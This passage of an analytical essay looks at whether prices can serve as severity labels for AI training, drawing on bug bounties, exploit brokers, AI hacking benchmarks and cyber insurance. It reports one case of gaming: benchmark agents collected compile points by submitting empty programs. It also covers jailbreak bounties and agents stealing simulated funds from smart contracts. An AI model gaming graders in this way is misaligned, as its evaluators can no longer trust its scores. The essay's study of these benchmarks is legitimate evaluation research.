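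Competing buyers also affect the price. Exploit brokers buy working attacks and resell them, often to governments that want the flaw to stay unfixed. In April 2024, the broker Crowdfense advertised up to $3 million for an attack on Chrome and up to $5 million for one on Android phones. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, from spring 2026, lists Google's maximum payouts as $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome and $1.5 million for an Android attack that compromises the security chip in Pixel phones, needs no action from the victim and persists on the device.

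The categories don't match exactly, but the price differences are large. Crowdfense's maximum is 12 times Google's for Chrome and about three times Google's for Android. Both buyers offer to pay more for the Android attack than the Chrome one, Google six times as much and Crowdfense less than twice as much. Models trained on the two lists would rank the attacks in the same order but learn very different ratios between their values.

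Brokers' prices may not track harm any better than bounties do, because buyers pay for secrecy, reliability and access to particular targets. An attack that a government uses against a dozen journalists could sell for millions, while a flaw in cheap home routers that lets criminals rob thousands of people may interest no broker. Munaiah and Meneely mention economic research that found a clear relationship between black-market values and bounties. If companies partly follow that market when they set bounties, the bounties will partly reflect what attackers want, which is related to what victims lose but not identical to it.

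### When reports became cheap to write

In 2026, AI tools changed the supply of bug reports much faster than the flaws themselves changed. The open-source tool curl is a well-documented example. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports that curl used to pay from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw. By early 2026, this had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

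Invalid reports earn nothing, but somebody still has to read them. If a fraction v of reports are valid and each report costs t to review, the full cost of finding one real flaw is:

cost per real flaw = R + t / v

Suppose reviewing each report costs $200 and a project can spend up to $6,000 per real flaw. If one report in six is valid, reviewing costs $1,200 per real flaw, which leaves $4,800 for the reward. If only one in 25 is valid, reviewing costs $5,000 and leaves $1,000. The amount left for the reward falls by almost 80%, even though the flaw is just as serious.

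Curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, but people kept finding flaws. In his weekly email of April 11, 2026, Stenberg wrote that security reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, and that their quality was high even though most people used AI to write them. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced an early release with fixes for 22 flaws, one of them "rather significant". Unpaid flaws supply no price labels, and neither do flaws in projects that never had money for a bounty, however many people depend on the software.

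Google has far more money than curl but made a similar decision. As of October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google attributed the decision to a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The reward table now lists no amounts for product flaws in any of its four tiers, from flagship to low-priority projects.

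The programme's rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the code) and will process product reports that arrived before the deadline. A flaw in Go could therefore earn a reward if someone reported it on September 30, but nothing under the same programme if they reported it a day later. Google may still pay for some of these flaws through other programmes, and has promised an update in early 2027.

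The Internet Bug Bounty, which also covers open-source software, had paused new reports by the spring. In July, the code-hosting service GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Google's prices for Chrome flaws fell and then partly recovered within about six months. In spring 2026, the company set a $500 base reward for memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some rewards were a tenth of their former size. Yet Google expected its total payments for the year to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million. One would expect this combination of lower prices and higher spending when supply grows.

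*Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in October Google quadrupled the base reward to $2,000 and brought back a $2,000 bonus for certain automated testing tools. The new amounts also apply to reports submitted after April 30 that were still awaiting a decision. If two people had reported equally serious flaws on the same day in June, and Google had decided on only one of the reports before the change, the person still waiting would have the higher base reward.

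The spring changes to Android rewards may be an even bigger problem for severity labels. Google said it would prioritize the kinds of flaws that are harder to detect with AI tools. This makes sense for Google, which can run those tools itself, but attackers can use AI tools too. A flaw that is easy to find with AI is therefore probably more likely to cause harm than an equally severe one that AI can't find. If rewards rise with the difficulty of detection, they can be lower for riskier flaws.

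A developer could avoid some of this by recording the date of each payment and the version of the reward table behind it, then training only on pairs from the same programme and version. Within a single table, the order of rewards often matches severity. Google's maximum reward for an attack on the Pixel chip is $1.5 million if the attacker keeps control of the device and $750,000 otherwise, and lasting control is clearly worse for the victim. But training only on such pairs would leave out comparisons between different companies' flaws.

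### Reports that people write to be paid

Price labels also have to be paired with descriptions, and in a bounty dataset the person who wrote the description wanted a high price. Stenberg said "every report is labeled critical" because of curl's $10,000 top reward, when he was explaining why people submitted so many bad reports.

Feng and colleagues tested whether language models can judge a flaw's severity from its bug bounty report. They collected 4,281 public reports and selected 240 from Huntr for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on full CVSS ratings. They then had eight models estimate the scores from the reports, using up to four styles of prompt. The best combination of model and prompt put 49.58% of the reports at the right severity level, compared with 39.17% for answering "medium" every time.

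Most mistakes were overestimates of severity. Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the reports too high, and the worst did so for 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Additional training on other bounty reports raised the best accuracy to 56.25%, but the researchers had chosen the training settings using the same 240 reports, so this figure is probably too high.

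One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and its author mentioned that the attacker could, for instance, plant login keys. The agreed rating for loss of confidentiality was "none", because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer chose "high", treating a possible next step as part of the demonstrated damage.

All eight models in the main test, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are old, and current models may do much better. Feng and colleagues tried a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. It did the arithmetic correctly but still went beyond the evidence on one report, which showed that users could change an account's email address without a password. Claude reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When Feng and colleagues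 reorganised the report to separate the reporter's claims from what the test had shown, the score fell to 4.2.

It isn't clear that the first answer was worse. Huntr's published score for this flaw was 8.1, which includes the takeover, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 3.5. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports. Vendors and researchers also have opposite interests when they negotiate a score, because higher severity usually means a larger reward. The models may appear to overrate some flaws because vendors underrated them.

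Exaggerated reports create a problem for price labels even if the final payments are fair. Suppose reporters exaggerate and experienced reviewers correct for it. A model trained on the reports and payments would learn that alarming language often comes with a small payment. That pattern holds for bounty reports, but the model could then underrate an incident that a hospital or a frightened user describes accurately in the same terms. Training on the reviewers' own summaries would reduce the problem, if companies were willing to share them.

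### AI companies' reward tables

Bounties for AI products look like the most relevant source of labels for an AI system, because they cover things that such systems do. The main published maximums are:

| Programme and date | Flaw | Highest published reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, March 2025 | exceptional security flaw | $100,000 |
| OpenAI biology, July 2026 | universal jailbreak of the biosafety test | $50,000 |
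| Google AI, October 2025 | attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product | $20,000 before bonuses |
| Google AI, October 2025 | theft of sensitive data from a flagship or standard product | $15,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | severe safety problem that the reporter can reproduce consistently | $7,500 |

*Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) uses the term "rogue actions" for attacks in which an outsider gets a Google product to alter someone's account or data, though the term suggests an AI system acting on its own goals. These flaws are in the $20,000 category, and bonuses can raise the reward to $30,000.

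Google's programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the AI reads) and alignment issues. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks users to report these issues through the product itself, which it says lets its safety teams diagnose the behaviour and carry out "model-wide safety training" (*Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*).

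This is a reasonable way to run a bounty. A company can usually fix a security flaw with a specific change to the code, then pay the person who found it. A tendency to deceive users can't be traced to a single line of code, and a thousand people might report it from a thousand different conversations. But this reason for treating the two problems differently is about how they are fixed and has nothing to do with how much harm they could do.

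OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its public safety programme may accept a flaw outside the listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It excludes general ways round its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as getting a model to use rude language or give information that anyone could find with a search engine. Severity does play a part in this exclusion, since both probably do little damage. OpenAI runs private programmes for more dangerous jailbreaks, which researchers must apply to join.

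The gap between OpenAI's safety and security rewards is harder to defend as a measure of harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that the company raised its maximum for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says the conditions for the $7,500 safety reward include high severity and clear recommended fixes. If these maximums were used as severity labels, the worst security flaw would count as 13 times as bad as the worst safety problem in the public programme, and twice as bad as a jailbreak that defeats the biology safeguards.

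OpenAI's own policy treats biological harm as more serious than its $50,000 jailbreak reward would suggest. Biological weapons are one of the main routes to mass casualties that its Preparedness Framework covers. The reward presumably reflects how much the company has to pay for a few weeks of expert work on a set test. Passing the test would not mean that someone could build a weapon, so the reward is a price for evidence about one safeguard, several steps away from the harm.

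OpenAI applied the July increase to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on July 27. After that, a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would earn nothing under the programme. The end of testing doesn't change how dangerous such a jailbreak is, because the danger depends on what the model can do and who can still use it.

If a developer recorded the excluded flaws as $0, a system would learn that hijacking someone's calendar is worse than any alignment failure, including covert sabotage by the AI. If the developer left them out of the training data, the system would have to infer the severity of alignment failures from the security flaws that companies do pay for.

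## What happens when AI hacking tests are scored in dollars?

Researchers can also use bounties and other prices to score AI systems on hacking tests. The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks that an AI agent completes. This rate gives a flaw in an abandoned hobby project the same weight as one in a bank's payment system. Some researchers therefore weight each task by a price, which serves as a severity label for the flaw being tested.

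In a 2025 project published by Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues argue that dollars are more useful than success rates for explaining risks to policymakers, engineers and the public. They note that attackers care how much money they can take, not how many bugs they find or how difficult the bugs are. They add that dollar amounts can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. In a test case called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, but each result counts as one success.

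### Scoring agents by bounties

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bounties of between $10 and $30,485. Agents get up to three attempts at each of three kinds of task. In Detect, they look for a flaw without being told what it is, in Exploit they attack a flaw described to them, and in Patch they fix one. An agent's dollar score for Detect or Patch is the sum of the bounties for the tasks it completed.

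Exploit tasks have no dollar score because Zhang and colleagues consider the harm from attacks harder to quantify, so the bounties value only the defender's work. For some flaws, the award is split, with 80% for disclosing the flaw and 20% for fixing it. A $1,000 award split this way would count as $800 in Detect and $200 in Patch, although the flaw is equally severe in both.

The Detect results show how dollars change the comparison between agents:

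| Agent | Flaws found, out of 40 | Bounties earned |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 5 | $3,720 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | $1,080 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $1,025 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 |
| Custom agents with o3-high and GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 |

The Gemini agent earned more from one flaw than the Claude 3.7 agent did from two. Dollar totals also differed among the three agents that found two flaws each, but with so few successes, the differences may mostly reflect which flaws each agent happened to find.

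In Patch, the best-paid agent fixed 36 of the 40 flaws and earned $14,422. This is less than half the largest bounty on the list, so no agent can have earned that bounty in full. In Detect, an agent that found only the flaw with that bounty could earn several times as much as the leader.

Zhang and colleagues also report that agents completed $9,700 of Detect tasks and $69,508 of Patch tasks. These figures are the sums of the eight agents' totals, so a flaw that six agents fixed counts six times. All the models are now old, and current ones would probably score much higher.

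### Scoring agents by stolen funds

Xiao and colleagues used smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker steal money directly, and the amount stolen gives the price. They chose smart contracts over bounties, arguing that putting a value on a flaw in ordinary software means speculating about its users, the later effects of an attack and the cost of repairs.

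Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 smart contracts that real attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, a simulator recreates the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, and an agent has 60 minutes to steal from the contract. An attempt succeeds if the agent gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. The researchers convert the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft, so the score also depends on currency prices.

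Ten models, given eight attempts at each contract, together stole $550.1 million in simulated funds from 207 of the 405 contracts. But the models could have read about many of the real thefts during training, so Xiao and colleagues separately counted the contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 stole at most $4.6 million from 19 of these.

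The amount an agent could steal seems to depend mainly on how much money the contract held. For 48 contracts that attackers robbed in 2025, Xiao and colleagues compared the stolen sums with measures of the code's complexity, such as its length and the number of functions. The correlations were negligible, between −0.02 and −0.10. The time between a contract's launch and the theft didn't predict the sum either. With only 48 cases, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

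A flaw the agents found in a newer contract is a clearer example. An agent could have made about $2,500 from it in October 2025, but nearly $19,000 from the same flaw in June, when more money was available in the markets for that token.

This dependence on assets is a drawback for measuring skill, because an agent could earn more than seven times as much for the same work. It is less of a problem for measuring severity, since a flaw that exposes $19,000 is worse, at least financially, than one that exposes $2,500. But a model that learned prices from descriptions of code would lack the most important information, the amount at risk. Its developer would have to supply that amount for each flaw and update the price label whenever it changed.

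### A few cases decide the total

Two of the 19 later cases, FPC and WebKeyDAO, made up 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 were worth about $370,000 together, or roughly $22,000 each on average. An agent that solved all 17 would score about a tenth as much as one that took $3.5 million from FPC alone.

Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts in its own test and took $3.7 million. One contract, FPC, accounted for $3.5 million, so the other 12 successes added about $200,000. If Opus had taken the same amount from FPC as GPT-5 did, its total would have been about $1.3 million, with the same 65% success rate. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few outliers dominate the total and call it an imperfect metric, but they prefer it to the success rate.

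Losses from real thefts are similarly heavy-tailed, with a few extreme cases making up much of the total. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) analysed 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of $7.76 billion. The eight largest accounted for 50.6% of the losses.

A single incident can reverse a comparison between kinds of attack. In Beyer's data, 12 cases of phishing and social engineering, which both involve tricking people, cost an average of $125.9 million each. The 37 cases involving errors in a program's logic averaged $8.1 million. But one phishing attack, on the exchange Bybit, cost $1.44 billion. The other 11 cases averaged about $6.5 million, less than the logic errors. A model trained on average losses would learn opposite rankings depending on whether its data included the Bybit attack.

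Changing the set of cases can have an even larger effect. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench in May with 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million on the updated benchmark, $15 million more than the next model.

The increase from $4.6 million to $35 million does not show that models became over seven times as capable. The 19 earlier successes were worth an average of about $240,000, compared with $2.9 million for the 12 new ones, so a model could score far more on the new set without being any better at hacking. The earlier total also combines the best results of three models, while the new one covers only Mythos Preview.

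Comparing models on the same 12 cases is sounder. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve all 12, and much of its lead came from cases that few or no other models solved. Only Opus 4.7 also solved the Truebit case, and no other model solved the Makina case. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the revenue of Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months. If Makina had held much less money, the same successes would have shown slower revenue growth.

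### Is the total a lower bound on harm?

Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million "a concrete lower bound for the economic harm these capabilities could enable".

AI agents could probably do more damage than SCONE-bench measures. The benchmark covers three blockchains and no ordinary software. It also excludes social engineering and the theft of private keys, the secret codes that control accounts, because Xiao and colleagues considered these attacks outside their agent's abilities. In Beyer's data, stolen keys accounted for 24.4% of losses, and phishing and social engineering for another 19.5%. Newer models can also steal more, as the update shows.

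But the tests also make theft easier than it would be in reality. Xiao and colleagues pointed the agents at contracts they knew were vulnerable, so the total leaves out the cost of searching for targets. Each agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, worth more than a billion dollars if that currency is ether. Attackers had already robbed all 19 contracts in real life, so an AI thief would have caused additional harm only by taking money those attackers would have left.

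In a further experiment, Xiao and colleagues had agents search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 in simulation, at a cost of $3,476, for a profit of $218. Outside the simulation, somebody rescued the money exposed by one flaw and returned it to its owners. A real attacker used the other to take about $1,000, so the actual loss was well below the simulated total.

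The claim is more accurate for severity than for risk. If an agent robbed a contract under the tested conditions, the victims would lose roughly what the agent took, and perhaps more if the theft lowered the token's price. Search costs, rival thieves and rescuers mainly affect how likely that loss is. The $4.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what the agents could have stolen from those contracts, but it isn't a minimum for the harm that would have followed.

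### Rankings change with the metric

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for AI agents that do professional work, recommends that anyone who reports a price-weighted score state where the weights come from, the level at which they apply, and how the scores are normalised (adjusted to a common scale). Normalisation can change which agent looks best.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, scored the same attempts in two ways. They collected 541 past thefts and had agents attempt 200 of them. One metric is the total profit in dollars. The other is the average, over all cases, of:

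case score = min(agent's profit / original attacker's profit, 1)

Under this formula, taking everything the original attacker took scores 1, whether that was $100 or $100 million. The metrics differ greatly because the thefts vary so much in size. The median theft in the full collection was $49,000, the mean was $2.1 million, and the largest was $513 million, nearly half of the total.

Six of the ten models had these results:

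| Model | Average case score | Rank | Total profit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | 1 | $57.4 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | 2 | $25.3 million | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | 3 | $45.5 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | 4 | $24.2 million | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | 5 | $44.7 million | 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | 6 | $35.0 million | 4 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same average case score, but GPT-5.5 made more than twice as much money. GLM-5.1 also made nearly $10 million more than GPT-5.4 despite a much lower average, presumably because it succeeded on a few contracts that held a lot of money. The remaining four models ranked in the same order on both metrics, and the rank correlation across all ten models is about 0.87. The choice of metric therefore matters most when comparing the stronger models.

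The average case score keeps part of what Xiao and colleagues like about scoring in dollars, because an agent that takes a third of the money scores lower than one that takes all of it. It seems to be the better measure of skill, since a single rich contract can't dominate the average. But it can't measure severity, because dividing by the original profit removes the size of the loss.

Requiring a profit also makes a score harder to fake. An earlier version of CyberChainBench gave 0.3 points for any program that compiled, and agents collected the points by submitting empty programs. Huang and colleagues now give no credit unless the agent makes a profit.

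EVMbench, another smart contract benchmark, bases its dollar score on prize money instead of stolen funds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it contains 117 high-severity flaws from 40 audits, mostly from contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws. Its detection tasks score agents on recall, the share of known flaws they find, and on the prize money attached to those flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best recall, at 45.6%.

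Gemini 3 Pro ranked third by prize money in the original EVMBench evaluation. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 combinations of models, settings and supporting software, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked last by recall, at 16.7%. This contrast is weaker evidence than the CyberChainBench results because the two rankings come from different attempts. Peng and colleagues also ran most combinations only once, and changing the supporting software alone moved some scores by up to five percentage points.

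Dollar scores can also miss differences that success rates show. Peng and colleagues had five agents try to repeat 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026. None made a profit, so all five would score $0. But in a separate detection test on the same incidents, four of these agents found between 43% and 65% of the flaws. Mythos Preview solved all 12 of its cases in results published that May, which suggests that such thefts weren't beyond AI for long, although the cases and test conditions were different.

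Errors in the severity labels affect both kinds of score. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, reviewed part of EVMbench and concluded that at least four flaws labelled high severity could not be exploited in practice. It argues that these errors are enough to reorder a leaderboard. Peng and colleagues' results support this, because four flaws separate sixth place from fourteenth in their detection ranking.

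OpenZeppelin audits contracts and is developing its own AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it named the four flaws and explained its reasoning for each, so other experts can check its conclusions. If it is right, an agent that correctly ignored these flaws would lose points. Weighting by prize money would change the size of the scoring error, depending on the prize attached to each false flaw, but would not remove it.

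## What do insurance claims and premiums say about harm?

Insurers pay for losses that have happened, unlike hacking tests, which assign dollar values to simulated thefts. Insurers also have good reason to check the size of a loss before they pay. But the payment also depends on the terms of the policy.

### From a loss to a claim payment

Suppose a company's AI agent deletes the company's order records. The loss leads to an insurance payment only if someone notices it, the company's policy covers it, the company reports it, the insurer accepts the claim, and the insurer pays. The company may not report the loss if it is small or if a claim would raise next year's premium. If 80% of the remaining losses met each of the five conditions in turn, only about a third of all losses would end in a payment.

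The terms of the policy then determine the amount:

payment = insurer's share × min(max(loss − deductible, 0), limit)

With a $10,000 deductible, a $1 million limit and a 90% share for the insurer, the payments are:

| Loss | Claim payment | Part of the loss paid |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $50,000 | $36,000 | 72% |
| $2 million | $900,000 | 45% |
| $40 million | $900,000 | about 2% |

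The two largest losses get the same price label, although one is 20 times the other. The smallest loss is labeled as no harm. A larger loss brings a larger payment only between $10,000 and $1.01 million. The label also depends on the cover the customer bought. With a $5 million limit, the insurer would pay $1.79 million for the $2 million loss, about twice as much for the same harm.

Insurers use "severity" in a narrower sense. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines it as the average cost per claim, so it excludes harm that never becomes a claim. For US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, Chubb's average rose from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It stayed stable for small and medium-sized companies. Chubb attributes the rise partly to business interruption and the cost of lawsuits over data breaches and privacy.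 Higher legal costs raise the average without any added harm to the people whose data leaked.

One large harm can also appear in claims data as many small ones. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports figures from a claims study by the broker Willis. Direct attacks on a company's own systems made up 58% of ransomware notifications (reports to an insurer of a possible claim) and 95% of the costs. Attacks through a vendor made up 42% of notifications and 5% of the costs, so direct attacks cost about 14 times as much per notification. But an attack on one vendor can hurt hundreds of its customers. If 1,000 customers each lose $20,000, insurers will record 1,000 small losses instead of one $20 million loss, unless someone links the claims to the same attack.

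### Why use claims at all?

The other sources of data on cyber losses, reviewed in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021), also have serious problems. In surveys, a few very large answers can dominate the total, and many companies refuse to take part. Court records cover only disputes that reach a court. Security vendors have an incentive to exaggerate threats. Three studies of publicly reported or operational losses found averages above $40 million, but Woods and colleagues argue that such datasets are biased towards large companies, whose losses are more likely to become public.

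Claim files avoid some of these problems because customers have to document a loss to get paid, and insurers check the documents because their own money is at stake. Claims also include ordinary losses that would never make the news. The Willis study found that insurance covered a large majority of cyber losses, although a study of claims can't include losses that nobody reported.

The largest companies may be missing for a different reason. The rating agency AM Best notes that many of them have moved some or all of their cyber cover to captives, which are insurers they own. According to Reinsurance News, the main US regulatory dataset on cyber insurance does not reflect this.

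Claim files contain descriptions of harm as well as payouts, and the descriptions may be more useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how US anaesthesiologists and their malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong in operating theatres. The Closed Claims Project turned the findings into safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s. This share measures severity by the injuries themselves, without assigning a monetary value to a death.

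### What a premium contains

A premium has four parts:

premium = expected covered loss + expenses + cost of capital + profit

The cost of capital is the return the insurer's investors require for keeping money available to pay claims in bad years. The expected loss is probability multiplied by severity, so a 0.5% chance of a $1 million payment and a 10% chance of a $50,000 payment each add $5,000 in expected loss to the premium, before the cost of the extra capital that rare, large payments require.

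Premiums and severity can move in opposite directions. As anaesthesia became safer, the average payment per paid claim rose, yet Trout and colleagues report that premiums fell substantially. Presumably the number of claims fell enough to outweigh the larger payments. A model trained on the premiums would have learned that anaesthesia injuries were becoming milder.

Competition also moves premiums. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that US cyber insurance prices fell for eight quarters in a row up to early 2026, while Chubb's average claim for large companies doubled. The loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, rose to 53% in 2025, so nearly half of each premium dollar was for something other than claims. Lower prices raise the ratio even when losses stay the same, but third-party claims were also rising.

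The usual argument for trusting premiums is that insurers lose money when they misprice risk, either by paying out more than they collect or by losing customers to cheaper rivals. Trout and colleagues say that pricing for nuclear power plants was remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very little data. Results in cyber insurance are less impressive. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, so the same premium could correspond to very different losses depending on the insurer.

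The argument itself also has a gap, because insurers lose money for misjudging expected losses but not necessarily for misjudging severity, which is what a price label is supposed to record. If an insurer believes that a loss is half as likely as it really is and twice as large, the two mistakes cancel, and the insurer charges about the right premium and makes its usual profit.

### Inferring severity from a list of prices

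A list of premiums for different limits can, at least in principle, separate probability from severity, which a single premium can't do. US insurers have to file their pricing formulas with state regulators, and Woods and colleagues give an example. For a shop chain with $50 million in revenue, one insurer's base rate is $5,225. The insurer multiplies this by 0.95 for a $25,000 deductible, which gives a premium of $4,964 for a $1 million limit. For other limits, it multiplies that premium by 0.809 for $500,000, 1.132 for $2 million and 1.245 for $3 million.

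Each increase in the limit matters only if a loss is large enough to reach the extra cover. If premiums equal expected payments, dividing the extra premium by the extra cover gives the average yearly chance of a loss that large:

| Layer of cover, above the deductible | Premium for the layer | Implied yearly chance of a loss that large |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | $4,016 | 0.80% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $948 | 0.19% |
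| $1 million to $2 million | $655 | 0.07% |
| $2 million to $3 million | $561 | 0.06% |

The insurer's real expectations are presumably lower, because premiums also pay for expenses and profit. Still, the table contains information about severity that no single premium does. The chance falls only slightly between the last two layers, so this insurer seems to expect that most losses above about $1.5 million would also exceed $2.5 million.

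Woods and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They found 26 suitable pricing formulas among California filings and calculated 6,828 prices for this hypothetical shop chain, each with its own limit and deductible. They then worked backwards:

1. Choose a family of loss distributions and guess its parameters.
2. Calculate the expected payment for every combination of limit and deductible, and treat it as the predicted premium.
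3. Compare the predictions with the insurer's real prices, and adjust the guess to reduce the average percentage error.
4. Repeat until the guesses stop improving.

They fitted six families of probability distributions to each insurer's data and kept the one that fitted best. A gamma distribution, which here has a fairly thin tail of large losses, was the best fit for 16 of the 26 insurers, with an average error of 22% across all 26. They then averaged the 26 best-fitting distributions to get the "County Fair" distribution, named after Francis Galton's estimate of an ox's weight from the guesses of visitors to a fair.

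According to this distribution, the shop chain has a 2.3% chance each year of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. Its expected loss is $428,000 a year, with a range of $107,000 to $749,000 depending on where losses fall within each band.

The expected loss of $428,000 is about 60 times the average base premium for cyber liability, $7,211. Since the method treats premiums as expected payments, most of that loss has to come from losses beyond what a standard policy would pay. Including one insurer, whose best-fitting curve has an extremely heavy tail, more than doubled the expected loss. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion on that curve make up 54% of the $428,000, although the shop chain's revenue is only $50 million and the insurer offered no limit above $5 million. Woods and colleagues call such estimates extrapolation. The figures for moderate losses, where insurers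 quote real prices, are more believable.

The method also has trouble comparing different kinds of harm. Insurers typically price other kinds of cover at a fixed percentage of the liability price, such as 36% for business interruption. Woods and colleagues therefore multiplied all the probabilities of liability losses by the percentage for each kind of cover. This produced expected losses of $154,000 for business interruption, $64,000 for ransomware and $51,000 for wire transfer fraud. Used as severity labels, these figures would make a liability loss more than eight times as bad as wire transfer fraud. In the model, fraud is less likely than a liability loss, but both have the same range of losses once an incident happens. Woods and colleagues say the assumption that every kind of loss has a similarly shaped distribution seems intuitively wrong.

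### Insurance for AI losses

Insurers usually do not price AI risk separately. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that never mention AI but may cover its failures. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), directors' and officers' insurance might cover a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about a company's AI, while cyber or property insurance might cover the failure of an AI logistics platform. An insurer could pay for both without recording either as an AI loss. This may partly explain why Willis found that AI was not yet a stand-alone driver of cyber claims.

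Silence can also lead to disputes, as a think-tank warned insurance brokers in September (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports the warning). Insurers have started to settle the question by excluding AI. Verisk, whose ISO division drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026:

| Form | Policy it changes | Harms it removes if they arise from generative AI |
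|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", reports that the forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. That definition covers an agent that deletes files as well as a chatbot that gives bad advice. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI.

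An insurance exclusion can greatly change the label for a harm. Trout and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If a smaller company's AI tool did the same damage, its general liability insurer might pay up to the policy limit, but would pay nothing if the policy included the CG 40 48 exclusion.

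Recording an excluded harm as $0 would wrongly label it as harmless. Insurers exclude harms that they find too costly or too uncertain to price, and they have little reason to exclude trivial ones. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters might decline a risk altogether (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

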